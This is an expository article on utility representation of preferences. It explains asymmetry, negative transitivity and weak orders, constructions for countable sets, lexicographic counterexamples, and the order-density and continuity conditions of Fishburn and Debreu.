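# Can pairwise preferences always be represented by a utility function? Debreu's theorem, asymmetry and negative transitivity

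## What it means for a utility function to represent preferences

A utility function gives a number to each of a person's options, with higher numbers for the options they like better. Economists use such functions to describe what consumers want, and decision theorists use them to work out what a consistent person would choose. Machine-learning researchers fit them to records of past comparisons to predict new ones. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) traces this practice to a 1954 theorem by the economist Gerard Debreu.

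A preference compares two options, whereas a utility function assigns a number to each option separately. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border, 2012) points out that when someone says they prefer riding a motorcycle, the natural question is "to what?" It is not obvious that one number per option can reproduce every such comparison. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, so a hundred numbers can reproduce all the comparisons only if the comparisons are consistent with one another in some way. The question is what kind of consistency this requires.

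### From answers about pairs to numbers

Suppose an interviewer asks a person which option they prefer in every pair from a set, allowing "no preference" as a reply. Strict preference, written x ≻ y, means that the person prefers x to y. If neither x ≻ y nor y ≻ x, the person is indifferent, written x ~ y. Weak preference, written x ≿ y, means that the person does not strictly prefer y to x, and people usually read it as "x is at least as good as y".

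This scheme takes strict preference as basic and defines the other two relations from it. Fishburn (1970) does the same in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, partly for technical reasons and partly because people seem to think in terms of preferring one thing to another. This makes indifference a broad category, which will cause some trouble later. Fishburn counts x ~ y whether a person finds x and y equally good, is unsure which is better and declines to commit, or regards the two as impossible to compare.

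A real-valued function u represents the person's preferences if, for every x and y in the set,

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y).

Because the condition is "if and only if", u must give the higher number to whichever of two options the person prefers, and the same number to both exactly when the person is indifferent, that is, prefers neither. It follows that x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

A person choosing among coffee, tea, juice and water prefers coffee to each of the others, prefers both tea and juice to water, and has no preference between tea and juice. This covers all six pairs, and each row of numbers below represents these preferences.

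| | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| u cubed | 27 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| v | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

In general, if u represents a preference and g is any strictly increasing function, then g(u) also represents it, because g(u(x)) > g(u(y)) holds exactly when u(x) > u(y). The function must be strictly increasing because one that lowered every number above 2 to 2 would give coffee and tea the same utility, even though the person is not indifferent between them.

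Conversely, Bouyssou and Vincke (2007) note in *Binary relations and preference modelling* that any two functions that represent the same preference are increasing transformations of each other. To see why, let u and v both represent the preference, and map each value u(x) to v(x). Each value of u maps to only one value of v, because if u(x) = u(y), then x ~ y, and so v(x) = v(y). The map is increasing because if u(x) > u(y), then the person prefers x to y, and so v(x) > v(y).

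The sizes of the gaps between the numbers therefore carry no information. Under u, the step from water up to tea is as large as the step from tea up to coffee. After cubing, the upper step is much larger (19 against 7), and under v it is much smaller (1 against 9). All three functions fit the same six answers, so the answers can't determine which function is right. Utility of this kind is ordinal, meaning that it represents only the order of the options. Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the sizes of differences, and it requires more information than answers to "A or B?".

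According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists largely took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and derived preference from it, until Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that nobody could measure that quantity accurately and that social scientists should make do with comparisons. Preference then became the basic notion and utility a summary of it, and only then did it make sense to ask whether such a summary exists.

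### Two conditions that no representable preference can break

The first condition is asymmetry, which means that if x ≻ y, then not y ≻ x. A person who prefers coffee to tea does not also prefer tea to coffee.

The other condition, negative transitivity, is less familiar: if not x ≻ y and not y ≻ z, then not x ≻ z. Few people find this natural on first reading, and an equivalent form is easier to use:

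if x ≻ y, then for every z, either x ≻ z or z ≻ y (or both).

If we rename the options so that z is the middle one, negative transitivity becomes "if not x ≻ z and not z ≻ y, then not x ≻ y", and the second form is its contrapositive. For example, if a person prefers coffee to tea, then for any third drink, they must prefer coffee to it or prefer it to tea, so they cannot rank it level with both. A preference that is asymmetric and negatively transitive is called a weak order.

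Any preference with a utility representation must be a weak order. Let u represent ≻. If x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y), so u(y) > u(x) is false and hence not y ≻ x. This shows that ≻ is asymmetric. Now suppose not x ≻ y and not y ≻ z. Then u(x) ≤ u(y) and u(y) ≤ u(z), so u(x) ≤ u(z) and hence not x ≻ z. This shows that ≻ is negatively transitive. Both properties follow from the ordinary ordering of numbers, regardless of how many options there are. As Fishburn remarks, a preference that is not a weak order therefore has no utility representation, whatever the size of the set.

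Asymmetry and negative transitivity together imply ordinary transitivity (if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z). Given x ≻ y, negative transitivity requires that either x ≻ z or z ≻ y. Since y ≻ z, asymmetry rules out z ≻ y, so x ≻ z. But a preference can be asymmetric and transitive without being negatively transitive, so ordinary transitivity is too weak a test for whether a utility function exists.

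### How negative transitivity fails

Negative transitivity fails when a ≻ b and some third option c neither loses to a nor beats b. In terms of weak preference, c ≿ a and b ≿ c, so every failure is a loop, b ≿ c ≿ a ≻ b. Failures differ in whether each of the two weak links is a strict preference or an indifference.

If both are strict, the person has a preference cycle: a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a. A utility function would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which is impossible because no number exceeds itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, published by Schumm in 1987, of how judgements that are each sensible enough might form a cycle. Three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 and box 2 have equally attractive green and blue balls, but box 1 has the nicer red ball, so the person prefers box 1 to box 2. The person also prefers box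 2 to box 3 on the green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 on the blue ball alone, which completes the cycle.

If both links are indifferences, there is no circle of strict preferences. The person prefers a to b but is indifferent between c and each of them. A utility function would need u(c) = u(a) and u(c) = u(b), yet u(a) > u(b), which is impossible. In Fishburn's example, someone thinks that roughly $1,000 is the right sum to give a project, and likes other sums less the further they are from it. This person prefers $955 (a) to $950 (b), but has no sure preference between either of them and $1,080 (c), which is on the other side of the ideal. Because of such cases, Fishburn says that to assume a full weak order is to credit people with "a rather uncanny power of preferential judgment". A common explanation is that people do not notice differences below some threshold.

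The ornaments also show this second kind of failure. Among the red balls, the one in box 1 is nicer than the one in box 2, but the one in box 3 is tied with both. The green and blue balls follow the same pattern. If a utility function represented someone's preferences over the red balls, that person could not have reported those two ties, and so could not have built the cycle from them.

There is also a mixed case, such as a ≻ b ≻ c with a ~ c. Counting the possible patterns over three options gives some idea of how demanding negative transitivity is. Each of the three pairs has three possible answers, which makes 27 patterns, all of them asymmetric. Thirteen are weak orders. The other fourteen, more than half, rule out a utility function: two are cycles, six have one strict preference and two ties that conflict with it, and six are mixed. People do not answer at random, so experiments are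 needed to find out how often their answers fit one of these fourteen patterns.

### The same conditions in terms of weak preference

Many textbooks start from weak preference and require completeness and transitivity instead. Completeness requires that for every x and y, x ≿ y or y ≿ x. Transitivity requires that if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. If x ≿ y means "not y ≻ x", then completeness of ≿ is equivalent to asymmetry of ≻, and transitivity of ≿ is equivalent to negative transitivity of ≻.

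Completeness fails for a pair exactly when neither x ≿ y nor y ≿ x holds, meaning that both y ≻ x and x ≻ y hold. Asymmetry rules out exactly this case, so ≻ is asymmetric if and only if ≿ is complete.

The relation ≻ is negatively transitive if and only if ≿ is transitive. Negative transitivity means that if not x ≻ y and not y ≻ z, then not x ≻ z. Since "not x ≻ y" is equivalent to y ≿ x, we can rewrite this condition as "if z ≿ y and y ≿ x, then z ≿ x", which is transitivity of ≿ with the letters in another order.

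Border adds that converting between ≻ and ≿ loses no information. If we form ≿ from an asymmetric and negatively transitive ≻, the strict part of ≿ (x ≿ y but not y ≿ x) is the original ≻. Likewise, we can recover a complete and transitive ≿ from its strict part.

### "Indifferent" and "cannot compare"

*On the non-equivalence of weak and strict preference* (Rechenauer, 2008) disputes the match between weak and strict preference. The proof of the match relies on a definition that already implies completeness. If x ≿ y means only that the person does not prefer y to x, then anyone with asymmetric strict preferences automatically has complete weak preferences, even someone who has no idea how to compare x with y.

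Border gives the example of such a person being offered a holiday in Cork or in Ayr. Indifference would mean feeling that one is as good as the other, but the person may have no feeling that relates the two. More reflection might settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes gaps in preference that no reflection would close, and suggests as an example the choice between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda.

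Bouyssou and Vincke distinguish indifference from incomparability by having the interviewer ask "is x at least as good as y?" and then the same question with x and y exchanged. Two yeses mean indifference, one yes and one no mean a strict preference, and two noes mean that the options are incomparable. Asking "do you prefer x to y?" in both directions cannot tell indifference from incomparability, because both produce two noes.

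If weak preference is the starting point, x ≻ y means that x ≿ y and not y ≿ x. Strict preference is then always asymmetric, so its asymmetry doesn't show that ≿ is complete. For example, if the only options are Cork and Ayr and the person cannot compare them, ≻ is empty and therefore asymmetric and negatively transitive, but ≿ is not complete. So a complete and transitive ≿ still yields a weak order, but a weak order no longer guarantees that ≿ is complete. Rechenauer takes this as a reason to treat weak preference as the more fundamental relation. Karni (2011), in *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences*, instead examines a definition of weak preference that distinguishes indifference from non-comparability and agrees with the customary one whenever preferences are complete.

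A transitive weak preference can be incomplete even when its strict part is negatively transitive. Droganova and Iliev (2013), in *On the Preference Relations with Negatively Transitive Asymmetric Part. I*, describe the general structure of such preferences. The options fall into ranked tiers, and everything in a higher tier is strictly preferred to everything in a lower one. A tier may contain several groups. Options in the same group are equally good, while options in different groups of the same tier are incomparable.

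That is a tight restriction. If Cork and Ayr share a tier, and the person prefers a Cork holiday plus ten euros to the Cork holiday alone, they must also prefer Cork plus ten euros to Ayr. But ten euros is unlikely to decide the matter for someone who truly cannot compare the two places. If it doesn't, they have no strict preference between Ayr and either version of Cork, and negative transitivity fails as it did with the $1,080. Most real incomparability would therefore show up in the strict preferences after all, provided that the set contains options like Cork plus ten euros.

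Twenty years before Rechenauer's note, Gay and Modica (1988), in *Complete Irreflexive Preferences*, proposed the second form of negative transitivity as the definition of completeness for strict preference. For preferences without cycles, they prove it equivalent to requiring that whenever two options tie, meaning neither beats the other, they beat the same options and lose to the same options. Tied options are then interchangeable in every other comparison, which is all they need to share a utility value.

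Rechenauer is right about what completeness means, but the objection does not undermine the existence of a utility function for strict preference. It does limit what we can infer from the function. If u(Cork) = u(Ayr), the person may find the two equally good or may have no view, and we cannot tell which from the utilities.

### The short answer

A utility function cannot always represent pairwise preferences. Asymmetry and negative transitivity are necessary for any set of options, so a single cycle, or a single tie like the one in the $1,080 example, rules out a representation. For countable sets, whose members can be listed even if the list never ends, the two conditions are also sufficient, because we can assign numbers to the options one at a time. Uncountable sets, such as the points of a plane, require a third condition. Roughly, some countable subset of the options must be spread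 densely enough through the ranking to separate the rest.

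## Why asymmetry and negative transitivity suffice for countable sets

Every preference with a utility function is asymmetric and negatively transitive. To prove the converse, we construct a utility function u from a preference that meets the two conditions. When the set of options is finite, we can let u(x) be the number of options that x is preferred to.

### Counting wins

Write B(x) for the set of options that x beats, so that u(x) is the size of B(x).

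Suppose x ≻ y. Asymmetry and negative transitivity together imply ordinary transitivity, so x also beats everything that y beats, and B(x), the set of options x beats, contains all of B(y). B(x) also contains y, but B(y) does not, because asymmetry rules out y ≻ y. Therefore u(x) > u(y).

Now suppose x ~ y, and let z be any option that x beats. Since x ≻ z, the second form of negative transitivity implies that x ≻ y or y ≻ z. The person is indifferent between x and y, so y ≻ z. The same argument with x and y exchanged shows that x beats everything y beats. So B(x) = B(y), and therefore u(x) = u(y).

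If x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y). If not, then either y ≻ x and u(y) > u(x), or x ~ y and u(x) = u(y). So u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ≻ y.

Here is the count for someone who likes mangoes best, then peaches and plums equally, then apples, then bananas.

| | Mango | Peach | Plum | Apple | Banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats | all four others | apple, banana | apple, banana | banana | nothing |
| u | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

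No fruit gets a 3, because the peach and the plum do not beat each other.

The method fails on a three-way cycle, where a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a. Each option beats one other, so all three get the number 1, as if the person had no preference among them. The proof fails at the step where a must beat everything b beats, because b beats c but a loses to c.

Representing ties correctly requires more than ordinary transitivity. The argument for x ≻ y uses only asymmetry and ordinary transitivity, so it also applies to the person who prefers $955 to $950 but cannot rank either against $1,080. The counts are 1 for $955 and 0 for the other two sums. $955 therefore correctly ranks above $950, but it also ranks above $1,080, with which it is tied.

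For a finite set of options, the win counts also show whether any utility function represents the preference. If one does, the preference is a weak order, so the win counts represent it too. If the counts conflict with even one answer, then no assignment of numbers can fit all the answers.

### Neither condition implies the other

The three-way cycle is asymmetric, because each preference in it runs in one direction only, but it is not negatively transitive.

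In the opposite case, x ≻ y holds for all options x and y, including when x = y. Negative transitivity restricts a relation only where "not x ≻ y" is true for some pair. No such pair exists here, so the condition holds trivially, while asymmetry fails for every pair.

Fishburn calls asymmetry an "obvious" condition, but in the Stanford course notes *Decision Behavior*, Davies (2007) describes experiments that put it in doubt. In one, which Shafir published in 1993, people decided a custody case between two parents. Which parent the majority favoured depended on whether the question was whom to award custody or whom to deny it. An interviewer who asks about each pair once, in one wording, cannot detect this kind of failure, because a single answer per pair is automatically asymmetric.

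### Infinitely many options

Every interview ends after finitely many answers, so the counting proof covers every set of answers that anyone will collect. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, accept that science never strictly needs infinite sets of data. They allow infinite sets anyway, because working only with finite ones is awkward. For instance, scientists usually treat the readings of an automatic temperature recorder as continuous, even though its calibration rests on a finite number of decisions.

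Suppose a thermostat accepts any rational number of degrees (any ratio of whole numbers) from 10 to 30, and someone likes a setting less the further it is from 20. Every setting except 10 and 30 beats infinitely many others, so the win counts no longer distinguish 19 from 12.

The quickest repair is to weight the wins. Because the options are countable, we can list them and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Let u(x) be the total weight of the options that x beats, which is never more than 1. The earlier proof then works almost unchanged. If x ≻ y, then x beats y and everything y beats, so u(x) exceeds u(y) by at least the weight of y. Tied options beat the same options, so they get the same total.

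The usual textbook proof instead assigns numbers to the elements one at a time. It is longer, but it shows more clearly what an uncountable set would lack.

### Grouping the ties

Each group of tied options gets one number, so indifference has to divide the options into separate classes. Negative transitivity ensures that it does. If x ~ y and y ~ z, then not x ≻ y and not y ≻ z, so not x ≻ z. The same argument in reverse gives not z ≻ x, so x ~ z. In the thermostat example, 19 and 21 form one class and 20 forms another.

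We also need to be able to rank two classes by comparing any member of one with any member of the other. Tied options beat the same options, so if x ≻ y, everything tied with x also beats y. By a similar argument, x beats everything tied with y. So if one member of a class beats one member of another, every member of the first class beats every member of the second. Fishburn's Theorem 2.1 collects these consequences of a weak order. Its last part is that the classes form a strict order, meaning a weak order in which no two different classes tie.

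### Placing the classes one at a time

By Fishburn's Theorem 2.2, a preference has a utility function if it is a weak order with countably many indifference classes. The set of alternatives itself can be uncountable. For example, a thermostat that accepts every real number from 10 to 30 has uncountably many settings, but a person who cares only about how far the whole number on the display is from 20 has just eleven indifference classes.

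To prove the theorem, list the classes in any order, which need have nothing to do with how the person ranks them. List the rational numbers as well, for example as 0, 1, −1, 1/2, −1/2, 2, −2, 1/3, −1/3, 3, −3 and so on. The first class gets 0. After that, the mth class gets

- m, if it is better than every earlier class;
- −m, if it is worse than every earlier class;
- otherwise, the first rational number on the list that lies strictly between the numbers of its two nearest neighbours among the earlier classes.

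These are the first six steps for one listing of the thermostat's classes.

| Step | Settings in the class | Place among earlier classes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 and 21 | none placed yet | 0 |
| 2 | 18 and 22 | worse than all | −2 |
| 3 | 20 | better than all | 3 |
| 4 | 19.5 and 20.5 | between 0 and 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 18.5 and 21.5 | between −2 and 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 19.25 and 20.75 | between 0 and 1 | 1/2 |

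After six steps, 20 ranks first by assigned number, followed by 19.5 and 20.5, then 19.25 and 20.75, and so on down to 18 and 22. The procedure used only the person's preferences between settings, not the distances in degrees.

The construction can always continue. When a new class falls between earlier ones, it has nearest neighbours because only finitely many classes are already in place. These neighbours are the worst of the classes better than it and the best of the classes worse than it. There is always a rational number between two different rational numbers, so the new class can be given a number between those of its neighbours. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, single out finiteness as the step that guarantees the neighbours exist.

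The procedure also never needs to revise a number. Any two classes have definite positions in the list, say the 40th and the 900th. The number assigned at step 900 fits all the earlier ones, including the one from step 40, and no later step changes either number. *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides by Dean, proves the countable case with the same observation.

Together with the proof that a representable preference must be a weak order, this shows that a preference on a countable set has a utility function if and only if it is a weak order. Fishburn's later survey *Ordinal measurement* states this as a single result.

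### From Cantor to Fishburn

The method of placing elements one at a time comes from set theory. Two ordered sets have the same order if we can pair off their elements in a way that preserves every "before" and "after". Georg Cantor's *Contributions to the Founding of the Theory of Transfinite Numbers* (1895) proves that an ordered set without ties has the same order as the rational numbers between 0 and 1 if it is countably infinite, has no lowest or highest element, and has another element between any two of its elements. The real algebraic numbers, which are the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, meet all three conditions. So they have the same order as the rationals, even though they include numbers such as the square root of 2.

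Cantor's proof lists both sets and pairs the first rational with the first element of the other set. It then pairs each later rational with the first listed element in the right position relative to those already paired. A separate argument shows that no element of the other set is left over. Many later proofs alternate between the two sets instead. Huntington did so in 1904, and Hausdorff's 1914 book made the method standard, according to a history that Harkleroad quotes in *Back-and-Forth Again*.

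A utility function requires less than this. It has to give each class a number but doesn't have to use every number, so it is enough to go through the classes and find a rational for each. Only the rationals then have to be dense and without end points. The classes can have a best and a worst, with gaps between them, as the five fruits do. Scott and Suppes credit Cantor with the result for every countable order without ties, and restate it as a theorem about measurement.

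Garrett Birkhoff's *Lattice Theory* (1948) brought the result into the literature that utility theorists used. Fishburn describes the proof of Theorem 2.2 as similar to the proofs by Birkhoff and by Suppes and Zinnes. Birkhoff also stated the exact condition for uncountable sets without ties, six years before Debreu's paper.

Cantor's theorem covers orders without ties, so a theory of preference also had to group tied elements together. Droganova and Iliev find an older version of this grouping in an exercise by Bourbaki. Suppes and Zinnes also use it, but they start from two relations, preference and indifference. They assume that both are transitive and that exactly one of "a is preferred", "b is preferred" and "neither is preferred" holds for each pair. Fishburn starts from strict preference alone and derives these properties from asymmetry and negative transitivity. His assumptions are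 easier to test because an experimenter needs to check only two conditions, both on strict preference.

### Where the construction stops

Dean ends the countable proof by asking students why it does not work for an uncountable set. The immediate reason is that the classes cannot be listed. In a list, every class has only finitely many predecessors. With uncountably many classes, whatever order we place them in, some class has infinitely many predecessors. That class may have no nearest neighbours among them, and there may be no number left to assign to it.

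For example, suppose we have placed infinitely many classes, each better than the last, at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, and one class better than all of them at 1. If the next class is better than everything in the sequence but worse than the class at 1, it needs a number below 1 that is greater than every fraction in the sequence, and no such number exists. We could have avoided this by putting the top class at 2, but with uncountably many classes left to place, we may need more gaps than the number line can hold.

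A utility function can exist even when this procedure fails. For example, if the options are all non-negative real amounts of money and the person prefers more to less, there are uncountably many classes, but the amount itself is a utility function.

For some rankings, though, no procedure can work. Each class needs its own number, so Scott and Suppes rule out any ranking with more classes than there are real numbers. They add that some rankings with fewer classes than that also fail, such as the one that ranks pairs of real numbers by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. There are exactly as many such pairs as there are real amounts of money, which can be ranked by a utility function, so the number of classes alone doesn't determine whether one exists.

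## Debreu's theorem of 1954 and its correction in 1964

Economists use utility functions mainly for bundles of goods, such as two litres of milk with three kilos of rice. If each amount can be any non-negative real number, the bundles of two goods fill a quarter of the plane, an uncountable set. Economists nevertheless tended to assume that a consistent consumer has a utility function over bundles, and some textbooks kept the assumption for decades. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, rejects as "totally false" Fama and Miller's assertion that comparability and transitivity guarantee a utility function for bundles of any number of goods.

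Debreu addressed the problem in "Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function", a chapter of the 1954 book *Decision Processes*. According to Patrick Suppes's *Review of Thrall, Combs, Davis, eds., Decision Processes*, the chapter gives sufficient conditions for a numerical representation. The review also gives the standard example of a complete ordering that has no such representation, the lexicographic ordering of the plane.

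### A consistent person with no utility function

Lexicographic preferences rank bundles the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose the bundle (a, b) contains a litres of milk and b kilos of rice. A person with these preferences takes whichever bundle has more milk, and compares the rice only when the amounts of milk are equal.

These preferences satisfy both conditions. They are asymmetric, because if x has more milk than y, or the same milk and more rice, then y cannot also be preferred to x. They are also transitive. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x has at least as much milk as z. If x has more milk, then x ≻ z. If x and z have the same amount, y has that amount too, so x has more rice than y and y has more rice than z, and again x ≻ z.

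To check negative transitivity, suppose x ≻ y and take any other bundle z. Two different bundles never tie, so either x ≻ z or z ≻ x. If z ≻ x, then z ≻ x ≻ y, so z ≻ y. Therefore x ≻ z or z ≻ y, as the condition requires.

Yet no utility function represents these preferences. Suppose a function u did. For each amount of milk a, the person prefers (a, 1) to (a, 0), so u(a, 1) > u(a, 0), and the numbers between these two utilities form an interval. If c is more milk than a, then (c, 0) ≻ (a, 1), so the interval for c lies entirely above the interval for a. The intervals for different amounts of milk therefore never overlap.

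Every interval contains a rational number. If we pick one from each, different amounts of milk get different rationals. A list of the rationals would then give us a list of all the amounts of milk, but no list contains every real number. Given any list of decimals, we can write a new one whose nth digit is 4, or 5 if the nth number on the list has a 4 there. The new number differs from every number on the list, so the list is incomplete and u cannot exist.

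The proof uses only two amounts of rice, none and one kilo. *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* (Knoblauch, 2003) gives a similar example, in which the second attribute takes only two values. Suppose someone chooses the larger of two flats and considers whether there is a balcony only if the floor areas are exactly equal. If the area can be any real number, no utility function represents these preferences. Knoblauch's argument still works if the areas are restricted to an interval, however narrow.

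Preferences over a single dimension can also lack a utility function. Fishburn has an example on the numbers from −1 to 1 that we can adapt to the thermostat. When every real number from 10 to 30 is a setting, the function −|x − 20| represents the preferences of the person who wants to be as close to 20 as possible, with 19 and 21 tied. If the person instead breaks every tie in favour of the warmer setting, each pair, such as 19 and 21 or 18.5 and 21.5, needs its own interval of utility values. There are uncountably many pairs, so there is no longer a utility function.

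The number of intervals matters here, not the number of options. If milk comes only in rational amounts, we can list the amounts and give them intervals of length 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The interval for a starts at the total length of the intervals for smaller amounts, and (a, b) lies a fraction b/(1 + b) of the way along it. More rice moves a bundle up within its interval but never out of it. This utility function works even though rice can still come in any real amount, which leaves uncountably many bundles and no ties.

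Someone with lexicographic preferences who puts milk first would turn down a sack of rice for one more drop of milk, which few people would do. Knoblauch mentions an argument that reasonable individuals cannot have such preferences, because reasonable preferences should have a utility function. This is circular as a defence of utility functions, and Knoblauch points out that it does not cover groups. For example, the top executive of a team might choose between two alternatives and pass the choice to the second in command only when indifferent. If the top executive cares only about milk and the second in command only about rice, the team's preferences are lexicographic and have no utility function, even though each executive's preferences have one.

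No record of actual choices could show that a utility function doesn't exist, because scoring each option by the number of others it beats fits any finite record of lexicographic choices. The example shows only that no single utility function represents lexicographic preferences on the whole quarter-plane.

Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, accepted such preferences and replaced the single number with a list of real numbers for each alternative. A dictionary ordering of these lists reproduces the preference. Chipman proved this without any assumption about the set of alternatives, and showed that one number per alternative is enough under a further topological axiom. More recently, Michael Mandler has replaced the numbers with yes-or-no criteria, applied one after another. Both results preserve the ordering, but neither provides a quantity that one could plot or maximise with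 calculus.

### Countably many reference options

By Fishburn's Theorem 3.1, a preference has a utility function if and only if it is a weak order and the set of its indifference classes has a countable order-dense subset. A set Z of classes is order dense if, whenever one class is preferred to another and neither belongs to Z, some member of Z lies strictly between them.

Fishburn regrets that the condition "does not have a simple, intuitive interpretation". It may help to think of Z as a set of reference options. Whenever x ≻ y, Z must contain some z with x ≿ z ≿ y, and z may be tied with x or y. If z had to be strictly between them, even the ranking of five fruits would fail the condition, because no fruit ranks between the apple and the banana.

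Countable sets always meet the condition, since Z can contain every class. Amounts of money meet it because there is a rational amount between any two different amounts. Lexicographic preferences do not. For each amount of milk a, Z must contain (a, 0), (a, 1) or a bundle between them, and all of these contain exactly a litres of milk. Z therefore needs a separate member for every real number. The thermostat with broken ties fails in the same way. Nothing lies between 19 and 21 in the preference order, so Z must contain one of them, and the same holds for every other pair whose tie was broken.

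We can show that the condition is sufficient by extending the weighted wins used for countable sets. We choose one option from each class in Z, list these reference options, and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. We then define u(x) as the total weight of the reference options that x beats, minus the total weight of those that beat x.

As before, tied options get the same score, and if x ≻ y, then x beats every reference option that y beats. It also loses only to reference options that y loses to. So u(x) is at least u(y), and one reference option that treats them differently is enough to make it greater. There are three cases:

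- If the class of x is in Z, its reference option beats y but does not beat x.
- If the class of y is in Z, its reference option loses to x but does not lose to y.
- If neither class is in Z, order density supplies a reference option that loses to x and beats y.

Fishburn gives a longer proof that repairs the one-at-a-time construction. That construction failed at a class that had to be placed below 1 but above 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If Z is the set of classes already placed, this class has a nearest neighbour above it in Z, the class at 1.

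No member of Z can be the nearest neighbour above two different classes outside Z, because order density puts another member of Z between those two. The same holds for nearest neighbours below. Only countably many classes outside Z therefore have a nearest neighbour in Z, and Fishburn adds these classes to Z before assigning any numbers. He then gives each remaining class the number halfway between the least upper bound of the numbers below it and the greatest lower bound of the numbers above it. This number is always strictly greater than those below and strictly less than those above.

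To prove that the condition is necessary, we start from a utility function u. For each interval with rational endpoints that contains the utility of some option, we choose one option whose utility lies in it. There are countably many of these intervals, so we choose countably many options. If x ≻ k ≻ y for some k, then one of these intervals contains u(k) and lies between u(y) and u(x), so the option chosen for it lies between x and y.

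This leaves the jumps, which are pairs of classes with no other class between them. Each jump has an interval of numbers between the utilities of its two classes. These intervals do not overlap, and each contains a rational number, so there are only countably many jumps. The same argument ruled out a utility function for milk and rice. Adding both ends of every jump to the chosen options gives a set that is countable and order dense.

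Fishburn based the proof on outlines by Birkhoff and by Luce and Suppes, and notes that it also resembles Debreu's proof of Lemma II in the 1954 chapter. The chapter's main theorems concern a condition that economists find easier to check than order density.

### Continuity in place of order density

Debreu's theorems require a notion of nearness between options. A topology provides one by specifying which sets of options are open. In the plane, a set is open if each of its points has a disc around it, however small, that lies entirely in the set. A set is closed if the points outside it form an open set. In the plane, this means a sequence of points in the set never converges to a point outside it.

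A weak preference is continuous if, for every option y, the options at least as good as y form a closed set, and so do the options no better than y. For example, if a sequence of options approaches x and every option in the sequence is at least as good as y, then x must also be at least as good as y.

The theorems also use three properties of the space of options, and the plane has all of them:

- A connected space does not split into two non-empty open sets with no point in common. The plane is in one piece in this sense.
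- A separable space has a countable set of points with a member in every non-empty open set. In the plane, the points with rational coordinates are such a set.
- A second countable space has a countable collection of open sets, called a base, such that every open set is a union of sets from the base. In the plane, open discs with rational centres and rational radii form a base.

A complete, transitive and continuous preference has a continuous utility function if the space of options is either connected and separable or second countable. Mehta (1986), in *Existence of an Order-Preserving Function on Normally Preordered Spaces*, credits the connected case to Samuel Eilenberg in 1941 and the second countable case to Debreu in 1954. Other writers attach Debreu's name to both.

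The version for second countable spaces covers goods that come only in whole units. Suppose a consumer can buy any amount of rice but only whole bicycles. The bundles then lie on separate parallel lines, so the space is not connected, but it is still second countable, because every subset of the plane is.

Mehta's proof for connected, separable spaces derives order density from the topology. Suppose x ≻ y. The options at least as good as x form a closed set, and so do the options no better than y. These sets are disjoint, and a connected space cannot be the union of two disjoint, nonempty closed sets, so some option lies strictly between x and y. The options between x and y form an open set, so the countable dense set that separability provides contains at least one of them. This holds for every ranked pair, so the countable set is also order dense.

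A second countable space may have jumps, but only countably many. If x and y form a jump with x ≻ y, the options worse than x form an open set that contains y. Some set in the base therefore contains y and nothing as good as x. A jump higher up the ranking needs a different base set, because its lower end is at least as good as x. Since the base is countable, so are the jumps. We can form an order-dense set by taking one option from each non-empty base set and adding both ends of every jump.

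Lexicographic preferences satisfy every assumption except continuity. The bundle (1, 1) contains a litre of milk and a kilo of rice. The bundles (1.1, 0), (1.01, 0), (1.001, 0) and so on all have more milk, so someone with these preferences prefers each of them to (1, 1). But the sequence approaches (1, 0), which is worse than (1, 1), so the bundles at least as good as (1, 1) do not form a closed set.

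Changing the topology can make the lexicographic ordering continuous. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) gives the plane the order topology, which has just enough open sets for this. For each amount of milk, the bundles with exactly that much milk and some rice then form an open set. There are uncountably many of these sets, and no two overlap, so no countable set of points has a member in each. The space is therefore no longer separable, so it cannot be second countable either.

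Mehta's *On a Theorem of Fleischer* gives another form of the criterion: a ranking without ties has a utility function if and only if its order topology is separable and it has countably many jumps. Each of our two main examples fails a different condition. Lexicographic preferences over milk and rice have no jumps, since (a, 0.5) lies between (a, 0) and (a, 1), but their order topology is not separable. The thermostat ranking with broken ties has a separable order topology, since every non-empty open set contains a rational setting, but it has uncountably many jumps.

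A utility function can exist even when preferences are not continuous. The person who cares only about the whole number on the thermostat's display has just eleven indifference classes, and so has a utility function. The best class contains every setting from 20 up to but not including 21. The settings 20.9, 20.99, 20.999 and so on are all in this class, but their limit, 21, is not. These preferences are therefore not continuous in the ordinary topology, so no utility function that represents them is either.

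For ordinary consumers, Fishburn's Theorem 3.3 guarantees a utility function without using topology. It assumes a weak order in which the person always prefers more of any good. It also assumes that whenever x ≻ y ≻ z, some mixture of x and z is worse than y and another is better than y. Lexicographic preferences violate the assumption about mixtures. If milk is the first good, then (1, 0) ≻ (0, 1) ≻ (0, 0), but every mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 0) contains some milk, so it is better than (0, 1).

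Under these assumptions we can define a utility using the diagonal bundles (t, t), which have t litres of milk and t kilos of rice. For any bundle y other than (0, 0), diagonal bundles are worse than y when t is small and better than y when t is large. At the value of t where they switch from worse to better, the diagonal bundle cannot be better than y, because the assumption about mixtures would then give a smaller diagonal bundle that is also better than y, and the switch would have come earlier. By a similar argument, it cannot be worse than y. So it is tied with y, and t can serve as the utility of y.

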